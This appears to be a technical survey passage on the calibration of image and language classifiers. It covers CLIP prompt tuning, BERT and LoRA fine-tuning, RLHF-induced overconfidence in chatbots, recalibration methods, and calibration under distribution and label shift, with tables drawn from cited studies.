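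Recalibration helped about as much on skin lesions as on ImageNet and less on the other three tasks. Temperature scaling and its ensemble version were the most reliable methods on these four tasks, whereas isotonic regression and splines had been better on ImageNet. Smaller calibration sets plausibly explain the difference, at least for the ultrasound task. The ultrasound results are also very noisy because that dataset has only 780 images for training, calibration and testing combined.

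### CLIP before and after prompt tuning

CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, can classify images without fine-tuning. It turns each class name into a phrase such as "a photo of a cat", represents the phrase and the image as lists of numbers called embeddings, and computes the cosine similarity between them. It then multiplies the similarities by a constant $\tau$ and applies a softmax to get the class probabilities. Minderer and colleagues found this "zero-shot" use well calibrated for its accuracy.

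Prompt tuning replaces the words around the class name with trainable numbers and usually leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026) tested it on 11 image datasets. They split each dataset's classes into two groups, tuned on 16 images per class from the first group and tested on both groups.

| Method | Tuned classes: accuracy | Tuned classes: ECE | New classes: accuracy | New classes: ECE |
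|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 69.5% | 3.58% | 74.3% | 4.43% |
| CoOp | 81.0% | 6.35% | 68.3% | 12.45% |
| MaPLe | 82.4% | 3.19% | 75.2% | 5.76% |
| KgCoOp | 81.2% | 6.02% | 73.7% | 3.71% |

The reliability diagrams show underconfidence on the tuned classes and overconfidence on the new ones. *M-PFT* (Ahamed, Ansaff and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern. A single temperature therefore cannot correct both errors.

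The pattern varies in strength. MaPLe, which tunes the image side of CLIP as well, was slightly better calibrated than zero-shot CLIP on the tuned classes. KgCoOp, which keeps the tuned prompts close to hand-written ones, was better calibrated on the new classes. CoOp's average on the tuned classes depends heavily on one dataset of aircraft photographs, where its ECE was 25.7% and its accuracy was 35%. If that error were all underconfidence, average confidence would be below 10%, which seems unlikely, so CoOp may well have been overconfident there.

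Ahamed and colleagues propose a geometric cause. They argue that tuning pushes the embeddings of different class names closer together, which limits how far the probabilities of two classes can differ:

$$\left|\ln\frac{p_j}{p_k}\right| \le 2\tau \sin\frac{\theta_{jk}}{2}$$

Here $\theta_{jk}$ is the angle between the embeddings of classes $j$ and $k$. For new classes, Ahamed and colleagues argue that the tuned prompts move the embeddings away from their original positions, which inflates the differences. The limit on confidence is very loose. With $\tau = 100$ and two classes, an angle of only 2 degrees still allows a confidence of 97%, so the limit can force underconfidence only when two embeddings are nearly identical. Ahamed and colleagues also found only a weak correlation across datasets between the geometry and the ECE on tuned classes. Their training experiments provide stronger evidence,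 since pushing the embeddings apart lowered the ECE on these classes.

Other ways of adapting CLIP also affect its calibration. *D-TPT* (2025) reports that tuning prompts on unlabelled test images raised accuracy over zero-shot CLIP but worsened calibration. *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?* (2025) studies federated learning, in which several participants train a model without pooling their data. In its experiments, methods that changed the inner layers of CLIP's encoders produced better calibrated classifiers than prompt tuning.

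## Are fine-tuned language models overconfident?

Fine-tuned language models are usually overconfident, but the size of the error, and sometimes its direction, depends on the training method and on which number is used as the model's confidence. Classifiers built on BERT tend to be mildly overconfident. Chat models are often far more overconfident when answering multiple-choice questions, but fine-tuning on many examples of the task can remove almost all of the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

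### Head, token and stated confidence

A BERT-type classifier has a classification head, so its confidence is the largest softmax probability over the labels, just as for an image network.

A generative model, such as a chatbot, gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It has no classification head for the task, so the developer uses the probabilities of the tokens that stand for the possible answers. In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) had models predict whether a reader of a Luxembourgish news site would like a comment ("1") or dislike it ("0"). They divided each token's probability by the sum of the two, so a model that gives 60% to "1", 20% to "0" and the rest to other tokens has a token confidence of 75%. For answers of several tokens, researchers often use the geometric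 mean of the token probabilities.

A chatbot can also state how confident it is. This stated confidence is generated text, so it may not match the token probabilities. Suppose a model gives its answers a token probability of 99% but writes that it is 80% sure. If 90% of the answers are right, its token confidence is 9 percentage points too high and its stated confidence is 10 points too low.

Both overconfidence and underconfidence occur in practice. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for content moderation, found that the token probabilities of every general-purpose model it tested were overconfident. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), the models' stated confidence averaged 80.5% on questions that allowed a margin of 20 years, but 92.0% of their answers were right. The tasks differ, so these results do not show that one model makes both errors at once.

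### BERT and its relatives

In 2020 Desai and Durrett found that BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, were well calibrated without any correction on data like their training data, as Khan and Misri summarise. Later results are less favourable. Besides their image classifiers, Ao and colleagues tested language models on film-review sentences (SST-2) and on tweets labelled by emotion or sentiment:

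| Data | Model | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | RoBERTa | 94.0% | 4.29% | 3.21% |
| SST-2 | BERT | 92.4% | 6.09% | 3.10% |
| SST-2 | DistilBERT | 91.1% | 8.00% | 4.17% |
| Tweets, emotion | RoBERTa | 83.4% | 3.66% | 2.70% |
| Tweets, emotion | BERT | 81.0% | 4.52% | 1.66% |
| Tweets, emotion | DistilBERT | 80.2% | 15.70% | 6.52% |
| Tweets, sentiment | RoBERTa | 72.4% | 2.16% | 1.96% |
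| Tweets, sentiment | XLM-RoBERTa | 68.2% | 4.64% | 3.35% |

Ao and colleagues' signed score points to overconfidence before scaling in every row but one of the eight, BERT on emotions. On SST-2, all three models remained overconfident after scaling. Ao and colleagues do not list average confidence, but it can exceed accuracy by no more than the ECE, so before scaling it was at most 98.3% for RoBERTa and 99.1% for DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. If nearly all the calibration errors were in one direction, the least accurate of the three models was also the most confident.

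Some specialised models are much worse calibrated. *On-Device Named-Entity Recognition* (2026) measured an ECE between 24% and 47% for three versions of GLiNER, a model that finds names of people, places and organisations in text. Every point in the reliability diagrams lay on the overconfident side. On a set of news texts, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 45% to 28%, which is still too high to read the scores as probabilities.

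The ECE also treats each example's label as certain, although people often disagree about what a text means. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) compared recalibrated probabilities with the distribution of human judgements. In all nine comparisons, the temperature that best fitted the human judgements was higher than the one that best fitted single labels. For DistilBERT on one set of sentence pairs, it was 3.48 times as high. The remaining gap averaged 0.079 for language and 0.003 for images, and isotonic regression did not remove it either.

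### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper alternative to changing all of a model's weights. It freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains only a small correction,

$$W' = W + \alpha AB$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed factor and $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices. If $W$ has 1,024 rows and columns and the rank is 8, the correction has 16,384 trainable numbers instead of about a million.

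Fewer trainable numbers might be expected to mean less overfitting and so less overconfidence. Trojan and Gebala (2026), in *HypeLoRA*, compared the two approaches on the larger version of RoBERTa. The table shows five two-class tasks from their study, with the variation between training runs:

| Task | Training examples | ECE, full fine-tuning | ECE, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 2,500 | 10.4% ± 4.5 | 12.4% ± 0.7 |
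| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 3,700 | 11.1% ± 2.3 | 8.8% ± 1.2 |
| CoLA (is a sentence acceptable English?) | 8,500 | 13.6% ± 0.8 | 12.0% ± 2.5 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 3.5% ± 1.7 | 4.6% ± 0.1 |
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 105,000 | 7.2% ± 0.2 | 3.6% ± 1.1 |

LoRA was clearly better only on QNLI. On the other four tasks, the differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

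On QNLI, the fully fine-tuned model had an accuracy of 92.6%, and its average confidence must have been close to 100%. A model with that accuracy and 100% confidence in every answer would have an ECE of 7.4% and a Brier score of 0.147, and the measured values were 7.2% and 0.145. With LoRA, accuracy was 93.1% and average confidence was at most 96.7%.

Recalibration with temperature scaling also lowered the ECE of ordinary LoRA models in *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), although the paper's own training method gave better accuracy and calibration.

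### A classifier with the wrong temperatures

Khan and Misri list average confidence beside accuracy for Laya, the classifier discussed earlier, whose overconfidence and underconfidence partly cancel. Laya comes with a stored temperature for each type of question. The table compares the temperatures in use with those that best fitted Khan and Misri's data:

| Question type | Average confidence | Accuracy | Temperature in use | Best temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
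|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice, 3–5 options | 63.3% | 68.7% | 1.76 | 1.33 | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| Choice, 11 or more options | 94.7% | 72.2% | 0.50 | 2.10 | 22.5% | 5.9% |
| Score, 3–5 levels | 66.7% | 58.4% | 1.25 | 1.29 | 13.7% | 11.6% |
| Yes or no | 84.3% | 96.0% | 1.98 | 0.94 | 15.4% | 6.8% |

For both types of choice question, the best temperature is above 1, so the raw logits were overconfident. The stored temperature of 1.76 overcorrected for this on questions with three to five options and made the model underconfident. For questions with 11 or more options, the stored temperature was 0.1006, which the program raised to its minimum of 0.5. Dividing by 0.5 doubled the logits and made the overconfidence worse. The calibration errors in the final probabilities therefore came largely from the recalibration, though a user who saw only those probabilities would have attributed them to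 the network.

The best temperature of 2.10 is uncertain because Khan and Misri worked from probabilities rounded to four decimals, many of which had become zero. Other ways of replacing the zeros give a best temperature as low as about 1.1.

### Instruction tuning and human feedback

Developers pre-train a generative model to predict the next token by minimising the log loss. The log loss is a proper score, so it favours accurate probabilities. They then turn the model into a chatbot in two main steps. In instruction tuning, they train it on examples of good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect people's preferences between responses, train a reward model to predict those preferences and adjust the chatbot to earn a higher reward.

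Reward is not a proper score. If one answer has a 70% chance of being right and the other 30%, a model that earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one does best by always choosing the first. Developers limit this effect with a penalty for moving away from the original probabilities $p(y)$. With a penalty of strength $\beta$ and an expected reward $r(y)$ for each answer, the best new probabilities are

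$$q(y) \propto p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and rewards of 0.7 and 0.3, the odds of the first answer rise by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55. A well-calibrated confidence of 70% becomes 99.2%, although the answer is still right only 70% of the time. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites earlier work showing a further problem with real reward models, which tend to favour confident responses whether or not these are correct.

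Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the original and chatbot versions of six models on MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They tested the chatbot versions both with a plain prompt and with the chat format that marks the user's and the assistant's turns.

| Model | Original: accuracy | Original: ECE | Chatbot, plain prompt: accuracy | Chatbot, plain prompt: ECE | Chatbot, chat format: accuracy | Chatbot, chat format: ECE |
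|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 6.6% | 68.8% | 11.8% | 69.1% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 5.7% | 78.6% | 8.0% | 79.3% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 4.3% | 69.8% | 24.0% | 73.0% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 4.0% | 82.1% | 11.3% | 83.2% | 13.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 6.2% | 57.0% | 38.4% | 58.1% | 42.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 10.3% | 74.4% | 22.3% | 74.5% | 24.5% |

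Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average and ECE by 13.1 points. The chat format added another 2.7 points of ECE, so most of the increase in ECE came from the training. The comparison cannot separate the effects of instruction tuning and RLHF, because the chatbot versions had been through all of post-training.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues state that they computed the ECE over all four options, but their figures are consistent only with an ECE computed over the top answer. Gemma 3 4B had an accuracy of 58.1% and an ECE of 42%. A model with that accuracy and 100% confidence in every answer would have an ECE of 21% over all options and 42% over top answers alone. Gemma 3 4B's average confidence was therefore close to 100%.

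Post-training does not always have this effect. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on recognising what a user wants, such as setting an alarm, and found that instruction tuning did not generally worsen calibration. After instruction tuning, ECE fell from 17.3% to 6.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 39.6% to 32.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. The study used only 500 examples and calculated confidence from the whole generated answer, so it may not contradict the MMLU results. But it does show that a rise in ECE on multiple-choice questions does not necessarily extend to other tasks.

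Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, also describe overconfidence as the main calibration error of models trained on human preferences. But they chose their four models partly for their poor calibration, so their experiments cannot show how common overconfidence is.

### Recalibrating token probabilities

In *Safety-Flag*, the best temperatures for the moderation models ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. If the logits of two options differ by 9, a temperature of 9 lowers the confidence in the higher-scoring option from 99.99% to 73%. Across 20 random splits, a single temperature reduced the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any moderation decision.

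*Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) compared temperature scaling, Platt scaling, beta calibration and isotonic regression on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. It used MMLU; AmbigQA, where the model writes its own answers to questions that may be ambiguous; and 684 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. All four methods substantially reduced calibration error.

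Fine-tuning with LoRA also reduced the model's overconfidence. On AmbigQA, a version of the ECE without bins fell from 0.543 to 0.127. Recalibrating after LoRA often worked better than recalibration alone. This is plausible because fine-tuning can change which answers receive high confidence, whereas the four recalibration methods mostly keep answers in the same order of confidence.

### Fine-tuning on the task itself

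Schwager and colleagues provide the clearest example of fine-tuning that removes overconfidence. They trained two sizes of Ministral 3 for one pass over 57,185 likes and dislikes, then tested them on 13,759 reactions from other users. Average confidence in the table is calculated from their published figures for right and wrong predictions. The simple baseline uses only the share of likes among a user's earlier reactions.

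| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 64.8% | 59.0% | +5.8 points | 6.4% |
| Ministral 3 3B, before | 65.6% | 49.1% | +16.5 points | 16.5% |
| Ministral 3 3B, after | 70.5% | 70.9% | −0.4 points | 0.9% |
| Ministral 3 8B, before | 73.6% | 53.6% | +20.0 points | 20.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B, after | 75.3% | 75.8% | −0.4 points | 0.6% |

The gap closed because accuracy rose, not because confidence fell. The larger model's average confidence increased slightly. Its confidence also became a better indicator of whether a prediction was right. Before fine-tuning, it averaged 75% on right predictions and 72% on wrong ones. Afterwards, it averaged 78% and 66%.

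The remaining gaps of −0.4 points are within sampling noise. The standard error would be about 0.4 points if the test cases were independent, and it is probably larger because several cases come from each user.

### Confidence stated in words

When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the models how likely an answer was to be right, the chatbot versions were again worse calibrated than the originals. This time the models rated each of the four options separately, so only a quarter of the rated answers were right. The chatbot version of Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of 71% for its stated percentages. If all of this error was overconfidence, its stated confidence averaged about 96% across the four options.

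The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own earlier response than when it came from a user. The difference averaged 18 points for stated percentages and 27 points for verbal ratings such as "very high". Presenting the model's answer as the user's therefore reduces overconfidence without any training.

Nikas and colleagues also found that stated confidence was much less well calibrated than token confidence. Part of the gap came from their scoring, which counted any reply without a readable answer and percentage as a wrong answer with 100% confidence.

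A fitted function can correct much of the calibration error. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), isotonic regression usually reduced the ECE of stated confidence, in one case from 54.9% to 2.1%. That study compares confidence with a model's chance of solving a question over repeated attempts, not with whether a single answer is correct.

### Low calibration error with little information

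*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (Wang, Deng and Yang, 2026) shows why a low ECE after recalibration can be misleading. Social scientists use language models to rate texts, for example on politeness from 0 to 100. A rating counts as correct if it is close enough to a human's rating, for example within 10 points. Wang, Deng and Yang tested several kinds of confidence on 14 such scales from nine datasets.

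Platt scaling and beta calibration often cut the calibration error from above 0.40 to below 0.03. For DeepSeek-R1-7B, Platt scaling reduced it from 0.695 to 0.024, with confidence measured as the probability of the token "True" after a question asking whether the rating was correct. But the recalibrated confidences were nearly all close to the model's overall accuracy, so they hardly distinguished right ratings from wrong ones. Wang, Deng and Yang call this "resolution collapse" and prefer temperature scaling, which they say preserves the distinction.

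Their results for stated confidence do not support that preference. The Brier score here is the squared difference between confidence and correctness, which is half the two-class version defined earlier.

| Recalibration | DeepSeek-R1-7B: ECE | DeepSeek-R1-7B: Brier | Qwen2.5-7B: ECE | Qwen2.5-7B: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9% | 0.376 | 44.1% | 0.420 |
| Platt scaling | 2.6% | 0.157 | 3.3% | 0.215 |
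| Beta calibration | 2.9% | 0.159 | 3.3% | 0.216 |
| Isotonic regression | 3.1% | 0.161 | 3.9% | 0.217 |
| Temperature scaling | 28.3% | 0.250 | 17.2% | 0.251 |

Temperature scaling gave a Brier score of almost exactly 0.25, which is the score that a constant confidence of 50% always gives. It seems to have collapsed the confidences too, to the wrong value of about 50%, probably because both models stated high confidence but were right less than half the time. Temperature scaling can lower a single confidence from above 50% towards 50%, but never below it.

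On this reading, DeepSeek-R1-7B's accuracy was about 50 − 28 = 22%. A constant confidence of 22% would have a Brier score of about 0.17, only slightly worse than the 0.157 from Platt scaling. So the stated confidence contained little information even before recalibration. Platt scaling and beta calibration did not remove that information, because both apply an increasing curve, which keeps the predictions in the same order.

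Relying on uninformative confidence scores can distort research results. In a case study, Wang, Deng and Yang used GPT-5-nano to judge whether sentences from the US central bank's meetings favoured tighter or looser monetary policy, then estimated how strongly this stance was related to inflation. The estimate was 0.086 with human labels and 0.048 with the model's. Keeping only sentences with a stated confidence above 90 moved the estimate further from the human result, to 0.026.

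### Why small datasets can raise confidence

Fine-tuning often uses only a few thousand examples, and a large pre-trained model may soon classify all of them correctly. Further training can still lower the log loss by raising the model's confidence, as Guo and colleagues suggested for image networks. With two classes and a margin $m$ between the logits, the log loss of a correct prediction is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, which keeps shrinking as $m$ grows.

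Suppose a model classifies every training example correctly but only 90% of the test examples, with the same margin on all of them:

| Margin | Confidence | Training log loss | Test log loss | Gap on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.049 | 0.349 | +5.3 points |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 0.602 | +9.8 points |

Doubling the margin almost eliminates the training loss but greatly increases the test loss, while accuracy stays at 90%. With more training examples, the model is less likely to classify them all correctly, and each confident mistake reduces the margins.

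*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tracked language models through ten passes over their fine-tuning data. Token confidence rose on most outputs from one pass to the next, often while their quality fell. This supports the idea that prolonged training inflates confidence, but the experiment concerned generated answers and did not vary the amount of data.

Trojan and Gebala's results are consistent with smaller datasets leading to worse calibration. With full fine-tuning, the ECE was between 10% and 14% on the three tasks with fewer than 10,000 examples, and 3.5% and 7.2% on the two larger ones. The ECE was also higher on the smaller tasks with LoRA. However, the tasks also differ in difficulty, and a model can be more overconfident on a task where it makes more mistakes.

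Khan and Misri's retrained versions of Laya also hint at overconfidence. The training set had only 2,818 examples, and 25 of the 30 versions stored the highest temperature allowed, 5.0, for choice questions. One would expect this if fine-tuning had made the logits far too large.

Fine-tuning can also damage a model's existing calibration. *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) found that RoBERTa was well calibrated at its original task of filling in missing words. It argues that full fine-tuning makes the model forget features that support that calibration.

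Fine-tuning on a small dataset can reduce overconfidence. Nikas and colleagues did this on MMLU by training LoRA on 5,000 examples for three passes. Their model was already very overconfident, so its mistakes produced a high log loss, which training could reduce substantially by lowering the model's confidence. They also chose the training settings using a measure that rewards good calibration. The effect on confidence therefore depends on the model's initial calibration and when training stops, as well as the number of examples.

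## Does recalibration still hold when the data change?

Recalibration often holds only partly when the data change. It matches the classifier's confidence to its accuracy on the calibration set, but accuracy usually falls faster than confidence on harder inputs, which shifts the classifier towards overconfidence. A classifier that was originally underconfident can therefore be better calibrated on these inputs without recalibration than with it.

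### Why the gap moves

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to fit or recalibrate a classifier and the data it later receives. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, describes two main types. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the probability of each class for a given input stays the same. In label shift, the classes become more or less common but the inputs within each class look the same. With $P$ for the old data and $Q$ for the new,

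$$\text{covariate shift: } P(X) \neq Q(X),\; P(Y \mid X) = Q(Y \mid X)$$

$$\text{label shift: } P(Y) \neq Q(Y),\; P(X \mid Y) = Q(X \mid Y)$$

Even covariate shift can break calibration. Suppose half of the scans that receive 80% confidence are sharp, with 90% accuracy, and half are blurred, with 70% accuracy. Overall, 80% of the answers are right, so the classifier is calibrated at this level. If a new scanner raises the blurred share to nine in ten, accuracy at 80% confidence drops to 72%. A recalibration function takes only the classifier's output as input, so it cannot adjust confidence differently for sharp and blurred scans that receive the same output.

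The 20-layer ResNet that Seligmann and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 had a much larger error. Its accuracy fell from 92.5% on clean images to 68.9% on the most corrupted ones, while its average confidence fell only from 97.0% to 90.6%.

The effect on recalibration depends on where the gap started. In this invented example, a shift lowers accuracy by 16 points and confidence by 7, so the gap moves by 9 points:

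| Classifier | Data | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Familiar | 77% | 86% | −9 points |
| Original | Shifted | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Recalibrated | Familiar | 86% | 86% | 0 |
| Recalibrated | Shifted | 79% | 70% | +9 points |

The original classifier's underconfidence happens to cancel the effect of the shift. Recalibration removes it and leaves the classifier 9 points overconfident on the shifted data. The example assumes that confidence falls by the same 7 points with and without recalibration, which is only roughly true in practice.

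### Signed errors on shifted data

Seligmann and colleagues did not recalibrate their models, but their signed errors show how much the confidence gap changes with corruption. The table gives these errors, converted to confidence gaps, for CIFAR-10 at three levels of corruption. MultiSWAG is an ensemble of SWAG models.

| Model | Clean images | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Accuracy at level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
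| Single network | +4.5 | +8.0 | +12.8 | +21.7 | 68.9% |
| Ensemble of networks | −0.3 | +0.3 | +2.7 | +7.5 | 73.3% |
| SWAG | −4.2 | −4.7 | −3.1 | +1.2 | 69.6% |
| MultiSWAG | −9.9 | −11.7 | −11.7 | −8.2 | 72.8% |

By level 5, all 16 methods had moved between 1.7 and 22.2 points towards overconfidence. The movement was not always steady. MultiSWAG first became more underconfident because its confidence fell faster than its accuracy. SWAG was the best calibrated of these four models at level 5, but not on clean images, because it was underconfident on them.

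Natural shifts were often milder. On photographs from new wildlife cameras, a single network's accuracy fell from 81.3% to 70.8% and its gap rose from +10.4 to +14.0 points. On product reviews by new reviewers, the gap of a fine-tuned DistilBERT rose from +4.9 to +6.7 points. An ensemble of such models did little better, with its gap rising from +4.0 to +5.8 points. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the members of a fine-tuned text ensemble are too similar because they all start from the same pre-trained weights.

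On satellite images from later years, a single network's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 35.3 points. In the region of the world where it was least accurate, it was right 31.0% of the time with an average confidence of 83.6%. A figure caption in the paper describes these models as underconfident, but the accompanying results show that all but one were overconfident.

For five of the six ensembles tested on the wildlife photographs, the published figures for familiar and new cameras are almost identical, although single networks lost about ten points of accuracy on the new cameras. This looks like an error in the table. The remaining ensemble became more underconfident on the new cameras, with its gap going from −2.7 to −4.6 points, so a shift does not always move the gap upwards.

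### Newer and older ImageNet classifiers

Hekler and colleagues tested recalibration under shift by applying the recalibration functions fitted on ordinary ImageNet images, unchanged, to 97 other test sets. Ninety-five of these were copies of ImageNet corrupted in 19 ways, such as fog, blur and compression, at five levels of severity. The other two were ImageNet-V2, which contains 10,000 newer photographs collected by the original procedure, and ImageNet-A, which contains 7,500 unaltered photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them.

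Without recalibration, the expected calibration error (ECE) on ImageNet-V2 rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older networks (ResNet, ViT and Swin) but fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the newer ones (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT). On the corrupted images, the older networks' ECE also rose at each level of severity, while the newer networks' ECE fell.

Hekler and colleagues' reliability diagrams show why the two groups differ. Confidence rose relative to accuracy in both. The older networks were already overconfident and became more so, while the newer ones had been underconfident, so the gap between their confidence and accuracy shrank towards zero. The shift also changed the newer networks less. Their lower ECE is therefore partly real robustness and partly luck, because the shift happened to offset their underconfidence, as in the example above.

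As expected, recalibration made EVA's calibration worse. Compared with no recalibration, temperature scaling raised its ECE by 1.8 points at corruption level 4 and by 3.4 points at level 5. Every other recalibration method also raised EVA's ECE at these levels, and its ECE rose after recalibration even under the milder shift of ImageNet-V2.

Among the other networks, recalibration greatly improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A. ResNet and ViT, which were overconfident from the start, improved on both, because a temperature above 1 still corrects in the right direction when overconfidence grows, though not by enough. Recalibration hardly affected Swin on any of the data. Even after recalibration, the newer networks had a lower ECE under severe shifts than the older ones.

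On ordinary ImageNet, two flexible methods, isotonic regression and splines, had been better than temperature scaling. Their advantage also shrank as the corruption became more severe, and for ViT at corruption level 5, temperature scaling was better than both.

ImageNet-A consists of images selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, so a network of that design will have very low accuracy on them almost by construction. The corrupted images and ImageNet-V2 give a fairer comparison between designs.

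The newer networks' advantage carried over only partly to medicine. Hekler and colleagues applied 15 kinds of corruption, including black corners and stray lettering, to the skin-lesion photographs from their medical tests. As in the older pattern, the ECE of all four fine-tuned networks rose along with their error rate. ConvNeXt still had the lowest ECE, and BEiT's rose the least. Hekler and colleagues conclude that robustness on ImageNet comes from training, particularly pretraining on many similar images, rather than from network design. The skin results fit that explanation, but no experiment varied the pretraining alone.

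Network size may also matter. Minderer and colleagues found that larger networks were better calibrated than smaller ones when the data shifted, though slightly worse calibrated on ordinary images.

### Recalibrating for harder data

*Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (2020) found that networks remained overconfident under shift after the usual recalibration. It also found that making the calibration set harder, by altering its images before fitting, substantially improved calibration on shifted data. However, the alterations have to resemble the shift that eventually occurs.

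Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested a cruder idea, which was to add photographs of textures, unrelated to the tasks, to the calibration set. They tested it on eight tasks with natural shifts, such as new scanners, different hospitals and other regions. About one texture photograph for every ten ordinary calibration images worked well. Temperature scaling with these extra images gave the most consistent results under shift and was at least as good as a more complicated method designed for the purpose.

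The likely reason is that none of the classes is right for a texture, so the fit lowers confidence in general. The classifier is then underconfident on familiar data, and the gap between its average confidence and accuracy moves closer to zero after a shift. This would also explain why Roschewitz and colleagues found a higher ECE on unshifted data in several tasks. Networks that they trained with both label smoothing and a penalty on confident predictions behaved similarly. Without recalibration, these networks had the lowest ECE under shift in seven of the eight tasks, but often a higher ECE on familiar data.

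Ensembles were an exception, as adding textures often made them worse. The best approach was to fit an ordinary temperature to each network and then average their predictions. Averaging lowers confidence, so this order probably leaves the ensemble underconfident on familiar data, where fitting one temperature after averaging gave a lower ECE.

All of these methods give up some calibration on familiar data to improve calibration on harder data, so a developer has to judge in advance how hard the new data will be. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still list calibration under shift as an open research direction.

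### A changed mix of classes

Label shift, a change in how common each class is, causes a different error. When fitted to class labels, isotonic regression and the methods with an intercept make the average predicted probability of each class match its share of the calibration set, so the average is wrong if the class has a different share of the new data. Label shift can also affect temperature scaling, because the network has already learned the class frequencies of its training data.

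Suppose half of the patients in a calibration set are ill, and a classifier gives the right answer for 80% of the ill and 80% of the healthy. Its recalibrated probability of illness is either 80% or 20%. The hospital then uses it on 1,000 patients of whom only 100 are ill:

| Prediction | Patients | Correct | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 260 | 80 | 80% | 31% |
| Healthy | 740 | 720 | 80% | 97% |
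| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 80% |

The confidence gap and the ECE are both zero, although fewer than a third of the patients predicted to be ill are ill. The average predicted probability of illness is 35.6%, more than three times the true share of patients who are ill.

The exact cancellation depends on the two accuracies being equal. If the classifier is right for 90% of the ill and 70% of the healthy, the same change in the population gives it an average confidence of 83% and an accuracy of 72%, a gap of +11 points.

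If the new share is known, the correction is simple. With $\pi$ the old share of ill patients and $\pi'$ the new one, the corrected probability $q$ satisfies

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

In the example, the last factor is 1/9, which lowers a probability of 80% to 31% and one of 20% to 2.7%. For beta calibration or Platt scaling on the log-odds, applying this factor is the same as subtracting ln 9 (about 2.2) from the intercept.

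If the new share of ill patients is unknown, it can be estimated from unlabelled data. Moreo describes a method that Saerens and colleagues published in 2002. It averages the probabilities of illness over the new patients, takes that average as the new share, corrects each probability to match, and repeats. In the example, the estimate goes from 50% to 35.6%, then 26.9%, and eventually reaches the true 10%. A more recent method, LasCal, uses the label shift assumption to choose a temperature for the new data.

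These corrections fail if the inputs within each class also change, as they often do in medicine. In the chest X-ray and retina tasks of Roschewitz and colleagues, the scanner, the population and the frequency of disease changed together.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Developers can use average confidence to estimate accuracy on unlabelled data if the confidence gap on that data is zero. But they cannot check the gap without labels, and when the data shift, the estimate is usually too high.

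Guillory and colleagues found this problem in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) and proposed using the change in average confidence instead. In its simplest form, their difference of confidences (DoC) assumes that accuracy falls by as much as confidence does:

$$\text{estimated accuracy} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{old}} - (\text{confidence}_{\text{old}} - \text{confidence}_{\text{new}})$$

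One estimate of accuracy on the new data is the average confidence on that data minus the gap between average confidence and accuracy on the old data. The estimate is exact if the gap stays the same. If the gap on the old data is zero, the estimate equals the average confidence on the new data.

The CIFAR-10 results of Seligmann and colleagues can serve as a test. The table applies both estimates to the most corrupted images:

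| Model | True accuracy | Average confidence | Simple DoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 68.9% | 90.6% | 86.1% |
| Ensemble of networks | 73.3% | 80.8% | 81.1% |
| SWAG | 69.6% | 70.8% | 75.0% |
| MultiSWAG | 72.8% | 64.6% | 74.5% |

Simple DoC overestimates accuracy for all four models because the gap between confidence and accuracy moved towards overconfidence in each one. Average confidence gives a closer estimate for SWAG, but only because SWAG's initial underconfidence offset this change.

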